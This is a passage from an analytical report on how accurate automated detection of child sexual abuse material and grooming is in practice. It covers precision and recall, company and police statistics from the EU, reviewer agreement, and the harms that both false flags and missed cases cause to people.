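Their LLaMA model, which has one billion parameters and dates from September 2024, is tiny and old by current standards. Today's models follow context much better and handle many more languages, which has probably reduced some of the problems that the European Parliamentary Research Service identified in 2023. But a score of 0.99 on PAN 2012 leaves almost no room to measure the improvement, so better models need to be tested on better conversations. *Toward Integrated Solutions* (2025), a review of grooming research,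 finds that the standard metrics also handle rare cases and cultural differences poorly.

One partial remedy is to train a system on one dataset and test it on another, where the first site's conventions no longer help. Street, Ihianle and colleagues (2025) do this in *Enhanced Online Grooming detection employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis*, with a system that scores single messages and then works out what kind of people are talking to each other. This is a harder test than another run on PAN 2012, but it can't make up for a lack of real children in the data.

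### Yubo's 87%

Yubo's figures are unusual because they come from a live service. None of the companies that reported to the European Commission for 2021 and 2022 gave data on detecting grooming in text, according to the Commission's earlier report, reproduced by EU Monitor.

Yubo reported 87% "accuracy" for its grooming detection in 2024. This figure is precision, meaning that Yubo's own moderators confirmed 87 of every 100 conversations the software flagged. The equivalent for 2023 was about 80%.

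The precision figure does not measure how many cases were missed. Yubo counted 3,742 cases of solicitation in the EU in 2024. If there were 4,000 on the service, it would have found 94% of them, and if there were 40,000, it would have found 9%. Its precision could be 87% in either case.

Between 2023 and 2024, Yubo's EU cases fell by 45%, from 6,780, while its precision rose. A stricter threshold would produce both changes, but it would also make Yubo miss more grooming. A real fall in grooming combined with better software would produce the same changes. Moderators' judgements may also have shifted. Yubo's *CSAM EU Reporting obligations* says the company changed its policy on child enticement in 2023, and that this could affect the accuracy figure until moderators had mastered the new rules.

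Yubo could roughly estimate its software's recall from user complaints. If users reported 500 conversations that moderators confirmed as grooming, and the software had already flagged 200 of them, its recall on that group would be 40%. Children who don't realise what is happening rarely complain, so its recall might be higher or lower on their conversations.

Yubo has since become an adult-only platform that estimates every user's age, so these figures describe a service that has changed a great deal.

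### Early warnings and certain ones

An offender may ask only about school and hobbies in the first 20 messages. The intention may be obvious after 300, but by then the child may already have sent a picture. Some offenders ask much sooner. In a survey by Thorn, 40% of minors said that someone they had never interacted with before had contacted them and immediately asked for nude images.

*Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) treats grooming detection as a decision that the system makes again after every message. The system should raise an alert at a message that people have marked as risky and then stop, or stay silent to the end if the conversation is innocent. Long conversations therefore give it many chances to be wrong. If the risk of a false alarm is 1 in 10,000 at each message, and errors are independent, an innocent conversation of 500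 messages has about a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm.

Data for such tests are scarce. The dataset used in that paper has 11,802 normal conversations but only 69 grooming conversations with labels for each message. If a system caught 55 of the 69, its measured recall would be 80%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 88%.

To reward speed as well as correctness, researchers can use a latency-weighted F1. It reduces the ordinary F1 by a penalty that grows with k, the number of the message at which a correct alert comes:

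penalty = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−p(k − 1)))

score = F1 × (1 − median penalty)

The constant p sets how fast the penalty grows. For the penalty to reach one half at message 101, p must be ln 3 / 100, or about 0.011.

Suppose a company tests three settings on 100 grooming conversations and 10,000 innocent ones. The last two columns show the score if the penalty reaches one half at message 101 or message 201.

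| Typical alert | Grooming caught | False alarms | F1 | Score, half at 101 | Score, half at 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 21 | 60 | 90 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Message 101 | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Message 201 | 90 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

With the faster penalty, the earliest setting scores best, although 60% of its alerts are wrong. With the slower penalty, the middle setting scores best by a wide margin. The choice of p is a judgement about how much delay matters, which the data cannot settle. The metric also counts messages rather than harm, so it penalises a delay of ten messages about homework as much as a delay of ten messages in which an offender obtains a photograph.

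### A month on a messaging service

How many false flags a real service would get depends mostly on the base rate, which nobody knows. The following example assumes that:

- the service carries 10 million conversations a month, and 1 in 10,000 of them is grooming;
- the software has a recall of 78% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, the rough figures derived from the meta-analysis;
- a moderator needs two minutes per flag and works 150 hours a month.

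In the right-hand column, the company first uses account data to select conversations in which an adult writes to a child they don't appear to know. This selection is assumed to keep 2% of all conversations and 90% of the grooming.

| | All conversations | Selected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations analysed | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Grooming among them | 1,000 | 900 |
| Correct flags | 780 | 702 |
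| False flags | 450,000 | 9,000 |
| Precision | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| Moderators needed | 100 | 2 |

The selection removes 98% of the false flags but also 78 correct ones. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the remaining innocent conversations, such as those of coaches and tutors, look more like grooming than the average conversation does. The selection also depends on knowing users' ages, so it would miss an adult who successfully poses as a child.

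At the same error rates, Yubo could reach a precision of 87% only if 28% of the conversations it analysed were grooming. Its software must either be much stricter than the research models or analyse only conversations that something else has already marked as suspicious.

Confusion about what an error rate counts can change such estimates enormously. An internal European Commission paper of June 2022 assumed 10% false positives and took this as 10% of a million correct flags, or 100,000. EDRi calls this an arithmetic mistake and argues that the figure should have been 10% of all messages, or a billion a day. The Commission's answer was about right if it meant that 10% of flags would be wrong, and EDRi's was about right if the Commission meant that the software would flag 10% of innocent messages. The first reading implies a precision of 90%, which would be very optimistic for grooming detection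 across all private messages.

### Matching the response to the flag

A company can respond to a flag by showing the child a warning, stopping the adult from contacting the child, or reporting the adult to NCMEC and so to the police. Under the cost rule for thresholds, each response has its own minimum probability of grooming, equal to the harm if the flag is wrong divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit if it is right. The values below are invented, on a scale where an unnecessary warning does one unit of harm.

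| Response | Harm if wrong | Benefit if right | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning to the child | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Block on contact | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Report to police | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |

In the example above, only 0.17% of flags from all conversations are correct, too few to justify even a warning. For the selected conversations, the figure is 7.3%, enough to justify a warning but not a block. If moderators read the selected flags and confirm 90% of the real cases and 2% of the innocent ones, about 632 real cases and 179 innocent ones remain. That is a precision of 78%, enough to justify a report by these values. But the company would still report 179 innocent conversations a month, and 368 of the 1,000 grooming conversations would go unreported.

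Microsoft's plan for Artemis contains a similar scale, which combines what is happening with how sure the company is of people's ages, and requires less certainty for more dangerous acts. Sexual conversation between an adult and a child is "not a major concern" in itself if the software has inferred both ages, but it is an extreme risk that warrants action if both are known. A plan to meet in person is already an extreme risk when both ages are inferred, and an imminent one when they are known.

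Warnings are easy to send, but they may not work well on the children who most need them. In Thorn's survey, 32% of young people counted online friends among their closest friends, and only 14% of minors called people they knew only online "strangers". One in four had stayed in contact with someone online who made them uncomfortable. A warning about strangers may seem irrelevant to a child who thinks of the offender as a friend. At a precision of 7.3%, about 13 of every 14 warnings would also be false, so children might learn to ignore them.

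A block doesn't depend on the child's judgement, but it ends a friendship if the flag was wrong, and an offender can open another account or approach someone else. Only a report can lead to an arrest that protects other children, but it may come too late for the child in the conversation.

A company can combine these responses as the evidence grows. It could send a warning after 20 messages, impose a block if the adult then asks for secrecy or a picture, and file a report once a moderator has read the exchange. Microsoft already does something like this for video calls on some services. When account data and other signals mark a user as high-risk, software scans the live call for abuse imagery and switches off the video only if it finds some.

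## When a flag counts as wrong

Yubo's moderators confirmed 87% of its grooming flags in 2024. A judge might have confirmed fewer, and the suspended users fewer still. An error rate depends on who decides that a flag was wrong and at what stage. The percentages that companies, police forces and campaigners publish rest on four different tests:

- A reviewer at the company looks at the flagged item and does not confirm it. This should catch a holiday photograph that matches a hash by accident.
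- The company reverses its decision after the user appeals. A woman of 19 whom the reviewer took for 16 might succeed by sending an identity document.
- Police find no crime under their national law. Two 16-year-olds may have exchanged naked pictures lawfully.
- Investigators cannot prove an offence against a particular suspect. The picture may show the rape of a child, but nobody can trace the connection that uploaded it.

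In the last two examples, the software did what its developers intended. A real mistake can also go undetected. If the 19-year-old never appeals, the company will count the flag on her picture as correct in its statistics.

### The companies' figures

The European Commission collected error ratios from the five companies that reported under the interim regulation. Each chose its own method.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the company counted as an error | Out of |
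|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.14% (18 of 1,576) | 0.54% (10 of 1,834) | Hash matches that a reviewer did not confirm | Items flagged by hash matching |
| Meta | 0.32% (11,600 of 3.6 million) | 0.12% (1,800 of 1.5 million) | Items restored and account actions reversed after an appeal | Items acted on |
| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Flags on which moderators took no action | Flags for grooming and new CSAM |
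| LinkedIn | 0% (0 of 0) | 0% (0 of 0) | Account actions reversed | Appeals |
| Microsoft | None | None | – | – |

The 2024 column doesn't show that Meta's software is more than four times as accurate as Google's or about a hundred times as accurate as Yubo's, even though the ratios differ by that much, because each company's ratio covers different things. Google's covers only known images, the easiest target, and leaves out the classifiers it also uses. Yubo's covers the two hardest targets. Meta's includes only mistakes that a user complained about and Meta then admitted.

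LinkedIn's 0% comes from dividing zero by zero, which doesn't give a rate. The figure also seems inconsistent with the one complaint the Commission records for LinkedIn in 2024. Microsoft told the Commission it had too little data to calculate a ratio, but reported reversing its initial decisions on 34 items without any user appeals. A company that counted only successful appeals would have recorded none of these mistakes.

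The Commission concludes that reviewers "overwhelmingly" confirm material that software flags as possible CSAM. This is true of Google's hash matches, but Meta's figures cannot support the conclusion because they do not include reviewers' decisions. Yubo's moderators left a much larger share of its flags unconfirmed.

Google's low ratio also calls for some caution. Its reviewers presumably know that a flagged picture matched a list of confirmed abuse images, and a Dutch experiment described below found that people who know an earlier verdict tend to agree with it.

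### What appeals leave out

The Commission also published the number of appeals, which makes it possible to apply Meta's method to Google and Yubo. The rows for Google are based on the assumption that Google suspended the same accounts it reported to NCMEC.

| Company and year | Acted on | Appeals | Reversed | Success rate of appeals | Reversals as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
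| Google 2023 | 635 accounts | 297 | 10 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Google 2024 | 503 accounts | 216 | 19 | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Meta 2023 | 3.6 million items | about 254,500 | about 11,600 | 4.6% | 0.32% |
| Meta 2024 | 1.5 million items | about 76,900 | about 1,800 | 2.3% | 0.12% |
| Yubo 2023 | 7,720 accounts | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% | 0.6% |
| Yubo 2024 | 4,484 cases | 31 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

This method lowers Yubo's error ratio from 20% to 0.6% for 2023 and from 13% to zero for 2024. It also reverses Google's trend. From 2023 to 2024, the share of matches that Google's reviewers rejected fell by half, which suggests better accuracy, but the share of accounts it reinstated more than doubled, which suggests worse. With so few cases, some of that may be chance.

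A count of successful appeals leaves out wrongly flagged users who don't appeal. Users did not appeal about 93% of Meta's actions in 2023. Many of them presumably knew the decision was right. Others may have missed the notice, cared little about the picture, or been too frightened to argue with a company about child abuse. If the decisions that users didn't appeal had been wrong as often as the ones they did, Meta would have made about 164,000 mistakes in 2023 instead of 11,600, and about 35,000 in 2024 instead of 1,800. These estimates are probably too high, because people who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal.

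How many users appeal also depends on what they stand to lose. The number of people who appealed to Google was nearly half the number of accounts it reported, perhaps because losing a Google account can mean losing years of email, whereas a Meta user may have lost only one post. Yubo's appeals fell by 97% in a year, far more than its cases did, which seems more likely to reflect a change in what Yubo counted than in how its users behaved.

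Each company judges its own appeals, so if the second employee makes the same mistake as the first, the statistics don't include it. None of the companies reported a user taking a complaint to court. A company can also make a mistake by restoring material that it was right to remove. The Commission said it could not draw conclusions from the variation in appeals, partly because the companies had not explained why they reinstated material.

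### What the police find

Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) receives NCMEC's reports about users in Germany. According to a BKA leaflet, the office's staff check whether a report describes a crime, then work out which local force is responsible and send it the report.

| Year | Reports from NCMEC | Criminally relevant in Germany | Not relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180,287 | 89,336 | 50.4% |
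| 2024 | 205,728 | 106,353 | 48.3% |

The figures for 2024 come from *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025), a joint release by the interior ministry, the BKA and the federal commissioner on child abuse. The number of relevant reports for 2023 comes from a Bundestag paper (2025), which describes them as slightly more than half of the total, although they were slightly less. The share has barely changed since. Meister (2026) reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*, a June 2026 article for the German news site netzpolitik.org, that the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day and that about half were not criminally relevant.

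Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of parliament for the Left party, told Meister that almost half of the reports were false and that they intruded on the intimate privacy of minors in particular. The members who put the 2025 question to the government drew on the same figures but stressed that a considerable part of the crimes police solve in this field already depends on NCMEC's reports.

Vogtschmidt's reading goes too far if "false" means that the software made a mistake. The remark about minors suggests that many of these pictures may show minors. If so, the software probably recognised them correctly, and the reports were irrelevant because of German law. No company can apply the criminal code of every country its users live in. Memes and reports with too little information may also add to the share. The BKA's totals do not separate these reasons from misidentification, so software errors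 could make up a small or large part of the 48%.

Supporters of scanning cannot dismiss the 48% either. In 2024 it amounted to about 270 reports a day in which a company sent someone's private material to NCMEC, which passed it to the police, although there was no crime under German law. Those people lost their privacy whether or not the software was right about the picture, and officers had to read every report to find out whether it involved a crime.

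The German share leaves out every false flag that a company's reviewers or NCMEC caught earlier, and it is not a false positive rate. The police also make mistakes. Meister notes that the BKA has itself sent out reports of alleged child pornography that was not child pornography.

### From relevance to proof

Far fewer reports lead to an investigation of a suspect. BKA president Holger Münch said the agency forwarded cases from the 2024 reports to the responsible state authorities about 16,000 times, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. That is 15% of the relevant reports and 8% of all reports. A critic could therefore put the 2024 failure rate at 48% by counting the reports that weren't relevant, or at 92% by counting all those that weren't forwarded.

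The higher figure would be badly misleading. Münch also said that investigators can identify a suspect from 75% of leads. If this applies to all the relevant reports, they identified someone from about 80,000 of them, or five for each case forwarded. Several reports about one user would explain that ratio, though Münch's figures may not all count the same thing. He expected the 75% to rise to 95% if internet providers had to keep records of which customer had which IP address for three months. On that estimate, one lead in five fails only because a provider has deleted a record, which has nothing to do with whether the flag was correct.

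Other governments gave the European Commission figures from different points in the process. The table compares reports with whatever the authorities counted next.

| Country, 2024 | Reports | What the authorities counted next | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 205,728 received | 106,353 criminally relevant reports | 52% |
| Denmark | 10,918 received | 2,097 cases opened | 19% |
| Belgium | 26,752 sent by NCMEC | 4,284 actionable reports from social media companies | 16% |
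| Ireland | 13,334 received | 72 charges and summonses | 0.5% |
| Latvia | 6,618 sent by NCMEC | 30 reports that led to criminal proceedings | 0.5% |

These ratios differ mostly because countries count different things, so subtracting them from 100%, which gives figures between 48% and 99.5%, would not produce reliable error rates. Latvia counts only reports on which police opened proceedings, and only some of the reports it receives point to an offence connected with Latvia. Belgium began counting only actionable reports in 2024, so its total fell by 64% in a year. Irish charges may stem from reports made in earlier years, and the authorities were still reviewing the number.

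Sweden received 23,834 reports in 2024. It says it investigates fewer than it receives because some reports do not describe a crime under Swedish law and several may concern the same user. In 2023 its police ran a national operation to deal with reports they had set aside as early as 2018, so a correct report can go five years without a result.

### How far trained analysts agree

All four tests assume that a careful person can recognise CSAM. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, examined how reliably specialists do so. They interviewed 14 people from seven organisations, including hotlines, and then ran an experiment with the Dutch National Police. One police expert had already classified 2,031 images and videos. Two colleagues whose daily work includes reviewing such material classified them again as CSAM, animal pornography or "other". They could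 look at the earlier votes for only about half the items.

Two reviewers who put most items in the same category will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

| | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
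| Agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

With the votes hidden, the two specialists disagreed about more than one file in ten. The published values imply that they would have agreed on about 68% of files by chance alone, so their actual agreement was about two-thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Most disagreements were over whether a file was CSAM or "other", the distinction that determines whether a flag was right.

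Seeing the earlier votes removed most of the disagreement about images but hardly changed the result for videos, which usually contain more evidence. The two halves of the experiment used different files, which may account for some of the gap. But one reviewer admitted to checking colleagues' answers when in doubt, and said the temptation was greater with colleagues they trusted. Voting position was also a factor, as one of the two reviewers agreed with the other slightly more often when voting last (98.0%) than second (96.2%).

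The police had chosen the files to cover a range of ages and degrees of severity, so the 10.6% disagreement does not apply to flags on an ordinary service. Confirmed hash matches should be easier to agree on, while agreement might well be lower for borderline images flagged by a classifier.

### Why they disagree

The researchers went through 49 disputed files with the two reviewers. The most common reason for disagreement was that one of them recognised a picture as part of a known series. Under a ruling of the Dutch Supreme Court, a whole series can count as CSAM if at least one picture in it shows explicit abuse. So a picture that looks harmless by itself may be illegal, and only a reviewer who recognises the background or the logo will know. If such a picture is on a hash list, a Google reviewer who does not know the series could reject a correct match and record it as a false positive.

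Age came second, and the reviewers judged it from teeth and skin. They found this harder when the picture was blurred or the person was of an ethnicity less familiar to them. They also disagreed over whether a pose was sexual or a parent had photographed a child playing. A caption could change the answer, though they were unsure whether text inside the picture was legally sufficient.

When in doubt, the reviewers tended to choose "other", which avoids false positives but produces some false negatives. A heavy workload also makes false negatives more likely. One reviewer had gone through 120,000 images the day before and had "probably missed something". That is about four images a second over an eight-hour day, so the reviewer can hardly have studied each one.

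Earlier British research by Kloess and colleagues, which Rottier and colleagues cite, also found substantial agreement among people with police experience and similar trouble with age and context.

### What a third reviewer adds

Many organisations regard triple verification, in which three people must classify a picture the same way, as the gold standard for adding it to a hash list. Of the five organisations in the study that maintain or coordinate hash lists, only two require three votes. One has moved from three to two, one decides case by case and one prescribes no procedure. NCMEC, which reviews each file at least three times, did not respond to the researchers' invitation.

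In the half of the experiment with visible votes, all three reviewers agreed on 1,257 of 1,373 files. At least one dissented on the other 116, or 8.4%. Rottier and colleagues discuss this as a possible false positive rate of 8%, but it is the rate of disagreement among reviewers. A dissenting reviewer may have been wrong to call a picture innocent, and the experiment had no independent answer to check against, because it treated agreement among three votes as the truth. The first vote was unavailable for the files with hidden votes, so the study could not measure what a third independent opinion adds.

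In an invented example, 1% of innocent pictures are difficult to judge, such as those of adults who look 15. Each reviewer wrongly judges 60% of these to be abusive, but only 0.5% of the other innocent pictures, or about 1.1% of innocent pictures overall. Each reviewer also recognises 90% of abusive pictures, independently of the other reviewers.

| Votes needed to list a picture | Innocent pictures listed, if all errors were independent | Innocent pictures listed, with the difficult 1% | Abusive pictures listed |
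|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.1% | 1.1% | 90% |
| Two out of two | 0.012% | 0.36% | 81% |
| Three out of three | 0.00013% | 0.22% | 73% |
| Three identical votes, with repeat reviews | 0.0013% | 0.68% | 99% |

If all errors were independent, a third reviewer would remove 99% of the mistakes that two reviewers let through. If a few pictures mislead most people, the third would remove only about 40%. The organisation that moved to two votes had found little benefit from a third in its own evaluation, which fits the second case.

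The last row describes a rule under which disputed pictures go back for more votes until three people agree that the picture is abusive or three agree that it is not. One of the organisations in the study appears to work roughly like this. The rule leaves out almost no abusive material, but it lists three times as many innocent pictures as a rule that drops a picture after one dissent. An organisation using either rule could truthfully say that three trained people had confirmed every entry.

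The 14 interviewees split evenly on whether to require two or three votes in future. One called the third vote a "massive waste of time and reviewers", and another preferred a smaller, more accurate list to a larger one. All of them mentioned the psychological strain of looking at abuse.

Rottier and colleagues recommend three independent votes for criminal investigations. For hashes that companies use to remove material, they think two are usually enough, with a third for pictures that a reviewer marks as uncertain. Calling in extra reviewers only for uncertain pictures makes sense, but there is a case against the lower standard for hashes. Lawyers and a court will look at the picture again in a prosecution, whereas a wrong entry on a hash list goes to many companies, and some of them act on a match without checking the picture. The harm depends on how many people have the picture. A family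 photograph listed by mistake will match only the few accounts that hold a copy, but a popular pornographic picture of a young-looking adult could match thousands. A third reviewer's time is therefore best spent on pictures already in wide circulation.

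## What errors do to people

An employee can confirm a wrong flag. The best-documented example comes from Google. The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a stay-at-home father in San Francisco, whom it calls Mark. In February 2021 his son's penis was swollen and painful, and Mark took photographs to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment, so Mark's wife sent the clinic a few close-ups from his phone. The phone also copied the pictures to Google's cloud, where a classifier flagged them. Under Google's procedure, an employee would then have checked them against the legal definition of CSAM before the company reported Mark to NCMEC.

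Google disabled the account two days after Mark took the pictures. He lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. Google was also his phone company, so he lost his phone number and couldn't receive the security codes for his other accounts. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal within days and gave no reason.

Meanwhile, the San Francisco police had obtained a warrant for everything in Mark's account, including his searches, location history and messages. Mark learned of this ten months later, from a letter. The investigator had concluded that "no crime occurred" and had tried to contact Mark, but the phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again, without success.

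Google defended its decision. Claire Lilley, its head of child safety operations, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. A further search of the account had also found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it probably showed his wife and son one morning. According to the EFF, an American digital rights group, Google's employees had looked through all his family photographs. Such a search is quite likely to find a second picture of an undressed child in an innocent parent's collection, so the video added little to the evidence against him.

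The same thing happened to a father in Houston the day after Mark's troubles began. He had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request. A detective quickly cleared him after reading his messages with the paediatrician, but Google kept his account closed too. A reviewer looking only at the pictures would not have seen those messages.

NCMEC counted both boys among the "over 4,260 potential new child victims" about whom it alerted the authorities in 2021. That figure therefore includes at least two children whom nobody had abused, though it looks like a count of victims found.

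### Suspensions at Meta

In 2025, tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts, often for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 500 of them contacted the BBC, according to its article *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta admitted in June that it had banned some Facebook Groups by mistake, but denied a wider problem.

One of the users was a 21-year-old woman in Texas. Meta never told her which post had broken the rules, and she guessed that it was a picture of herself and a friend of the same age in bikini tops. Another was a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan. He appealed for a month, and a human moderator upheld the ban. Meta restored his account at the end of July and apologized. Hours after the BBC asked about his case, Meta banned him again, this time from Facebook as well. He got Facebook back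 two days later but not Instagram, and he feared that the police would knock on his door.

Meta often lifted a ban soon after the BBC raised it. The woman in Texas had her account back in about seven hours. This suggests that Meta had not looked carefully at the ordinary appeal, although a company may also reverse a ban after a journalist asks about it just to avoid bad publicity. The complaints can't provide an error rate, because some complainants may have broken the rules and many wrongly banned users may never have complained.

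In March 2026 Meta announced that it would give AI a larger role in bans and appeals. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that more than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking for explanations and human review. Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its human staff and catch 10% more violations. It added that its older tools had caused the five bans The New York Times had asked about.

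If Meta's claim is correct, the new tools reduce both kinds of error, but the number of mistakes could still be large. In describing Meta's action against child exploitation, The Wire's *Meta Says It Removed 160,000 Advertiser Accounts in India* (2026) reports that the company removed 4 million accounts worldwide in a year. If human staff would have wrongly removed 1% of them, or 40,000 accounts, 13% fewer mistakes would still leave 34,800 accounts wrongly removed.

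A German court case shows how little a company may know about its own decision. In December 2021, Meta blocked the Facebook page of Filmwerkstatt Düsseldorf, a non-profit film association. The association had recently uploaded a still from an Oscar-nominated film that showed Indigenous people in traditional dress. It asked for a review the same day the page was blocked. A month later, the association learned from Meta's website that the block was too old to review.

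Meta restored the page in May 2023, after the association sued. It told the court that it had removed 17 posts for child nudity but could no longer establish what they contained or rule out a mistake. heise online's *Court of Appeal* suggests that Meta's ban on nipples was the more likely trigger. In April 2025 the city's appeal court, OLG Düsseldorf (2025), ruled that Meta had abused its dominant market position by blocking the page without giving specific reasons or a chance to respond.

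The complaints also reached the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board agreed with Meta's decision to ban a man who had threatened a journalist. But many of the more than 750 eligible public comments it received came from people who said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The Board criticised Meta's procedures and set out principles for banning accounts. It made no formal recommendations, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, and its charter doesn't allow it to hear appeals from banned users.

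### The right image and the wrong person

Software can classify an image correctly and still lead police to an innocent person. In 2024, prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because the people reported had done nothing wrong. Criminals had taken over their accounts on several social media platforms and used them to post abuse material. Wilde attributes the figure of 2,300 to Markus Hartmann, the head of the prosecutors' unit ZAC NRW.

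A company that measured its precision by checking the images would count flags on hacked accounts as correct. A better classifier would not prevent these flags, and a second reviewer would only confirm that the image showed abuse. The account's records are more useful. If someone logged in from a new device in another country, changed the password and uploaded the material ten minutes later, the owner may well have been hacked. A company could check for this automatically and include the result in its report. But a real offender can also claim to have been hacked, so the records have to support that claim.

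Constantin reports that hackers also seized the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group in New York, and that Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after The New York Times intervened.

### What an appeal can repair

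The harm grows as a case moves from the company to the police, and an appeal to the company can undo less and less of it.

| Stage | Harm to an innocent person | What a successful appeal can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Loss of emails, photographs, contacts and customers | The account, if the company has kept the data, but not lost income |
| Report | NCMEC and the police hold a record of the suspicion | Little, since the company can send a correction but doesn't control their records |
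| Search | Strangers read private messages and look at family pictures | Nothing |
| Questioning or arrest | Fear, legal costs, lost work | Nothing |
| Stigma | Isolation, and doubts among friends and employers | Some of it, if the company admits the mistake in writing |

Police searched Mark's account within a week of the photographs. Even if Google had accepted his first appeal, the decision might have come too late to prevent the search. The Houston father was buying a house when he lost his email address, and his mortgage broker was suspicious until his estate agent vouched for him. The suspension itself caused some of the stigma he faced, months before a detective called.

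### What a missed image can mean for a child

A child whose abuse the software has missed receives no notice and cannot appeal. The consequences depend on what the software missed.

A new image may show a child who still lives with the abuser. In Louisiana, police arrested an infant's abuser within five hours of NCMEC's referral. If nobody had flagged the images, the abuse could have continued, because people are particularly unlikely to notice abuse in other ways when the victim is too young to speak.

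When a detection system misses a copy of a known image, that copy can keep circulating. The New York Times' *Child Abusers Run Rampant as Tech Companies Look the Other Way* (2019) describes two sisters whose father had posted pictures and videos of their abuse ten years earlier, when they were 7 and 11. One had dyed her hair and the other had started wearing hoodies because they feared that strangers would recognise them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, says in *Child Sexual Abuse Material Online* that some of it circulates for decades and that each new upload can victimise the survivor again. One missed copy among thousands adds little to that harm, but the person who sent it may also be abusing a child.

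If software misses a grooming conversation, the child may send a picture. The offender can then threaten to publish it unless the child sends money or more pictures, a crime known as sextortion. Italy told the European Commission that it had identified 130 child victims of sextortion in 2024, and 109 of them were boys.

Meta has also faced legal action over abuse it failed to prevent. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million. According to Education Week (2026), the jurors found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its services. In August the judge added a penalty and ordered changes for children in the state. Meta has said it will appeal. In September, MediaPost's *Meta Fails To Remove Sex Abuse Ads Featuring Real Children* (2026) relayed a *Wired* report that Meta had run advertisements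 containing CSAM.

The company seems to have banned innocent people for child exploitation while missing real cases, and moving a detection threshold would not have solved both problems.

### Rescues and convictions

The strongest evidence that detection rescues children comes from individual cases like the one in Louisiana, where each step from the flag to the arrest is known. Such cases prove that rescues happen, but NCMEC chose this one to present to the Senate, so we can't infer from it how often they happen.

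EU member states identified 22,473 child victims in 2024, according to national figures collected by the European Commission. But most of the total comes from Germany, whose figure includes children whom police found without a report from a company, and cases with no connection to the internet.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children identified, all countries with data | 20,071 | 23,329 | 22,473 |
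| Germany | 18,379 | 19,774 | 19,344 |
| All other countries | 1,692 | 3,555 | 3,129 |
| Austria, from NCMEC reports only | 6 | 13 | 6 |
| Convictions from NCMEC reports, Sweden | 123 | 95 | 14 |
| Convictions from NCMEC reports, Estonia | 1 | 13 | 4 |

The apparent doubling in the other countries between 2022 and 2023 is not a real trend either. Finland and the Netherlands gave no figures for 2022, and Malta switched from police statistics to a welfare agency's, which raised its count from 6 to 889. Without these three changes, the total would have fallen.

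Austria's much smaller numbers are more informative, because they cover only children identified through NCMEC's reports. Austria received 44,288 reports over the three years and identified 25 children, or one for about every 1,770 reports. This rate may understate the benefit, since a report about an Austrian user can help police in another country find a child.

The Commission accepts that nobody can calculate how many children the reports helped to identify across the EU, but infers that the number is "significant". It also says the available data do not allow "a clear link" between convictions and reports. Only Sweden and Estonia confirmed that all the convictions they counted resulted from NCMEC's reports. Together they recorded 250 in three years. The Swedish figure for 2024 is probably low because it includes only final judgments.

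Sweden and Estonia have a little under 3% of the EU's population. If the other countries obtained convictions at the same rate, the EU total would be roughly 3,000 a year. This estimate is very rough because police forces differ in how many reports they pursue. The number of people convicted could also be lower, since one person can have several convictions.

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the reports. Police might have found some of the children through a teacher or a relative, perhaps years later. Better records would include, for every child identified, the source of the first lead and whether police already had another. Investigators know this when they close a case, so collecting it would cost far less than most of the measures under debate.

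### How useless reports hide urgent ones

A false or uninformative report can harm a child it doesn't mention by taking up an investigator's time. If each of the 13 prosecutors at ZAC NRW works 1,700 hours a year, their 14,800 investigations in 2025 took an average of an hour and a half each. If it took half an hour to read and drop each of the 2,300 reports about hijacked accounts, that would use 1,150 hours, enough for about 770 investigations.

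The loss is greatest when officers can't tell which reports are urgent. Grossman and colleagues found this to be a common problem in their 2024 Stanford study of the CyberTipline. In an invented example, a police unit can investigate 500 reports a month and has to choose them more or less at random. A company then lowers its threshold, which doubles the number of reports and uncovers a few more children in continuing danger.

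| | Before | After | After, with reports that officers can rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Children in continuing danger | 20 | 25 | 25 |
| Reports investigated | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Children reached | 10 | 6 | 21 |

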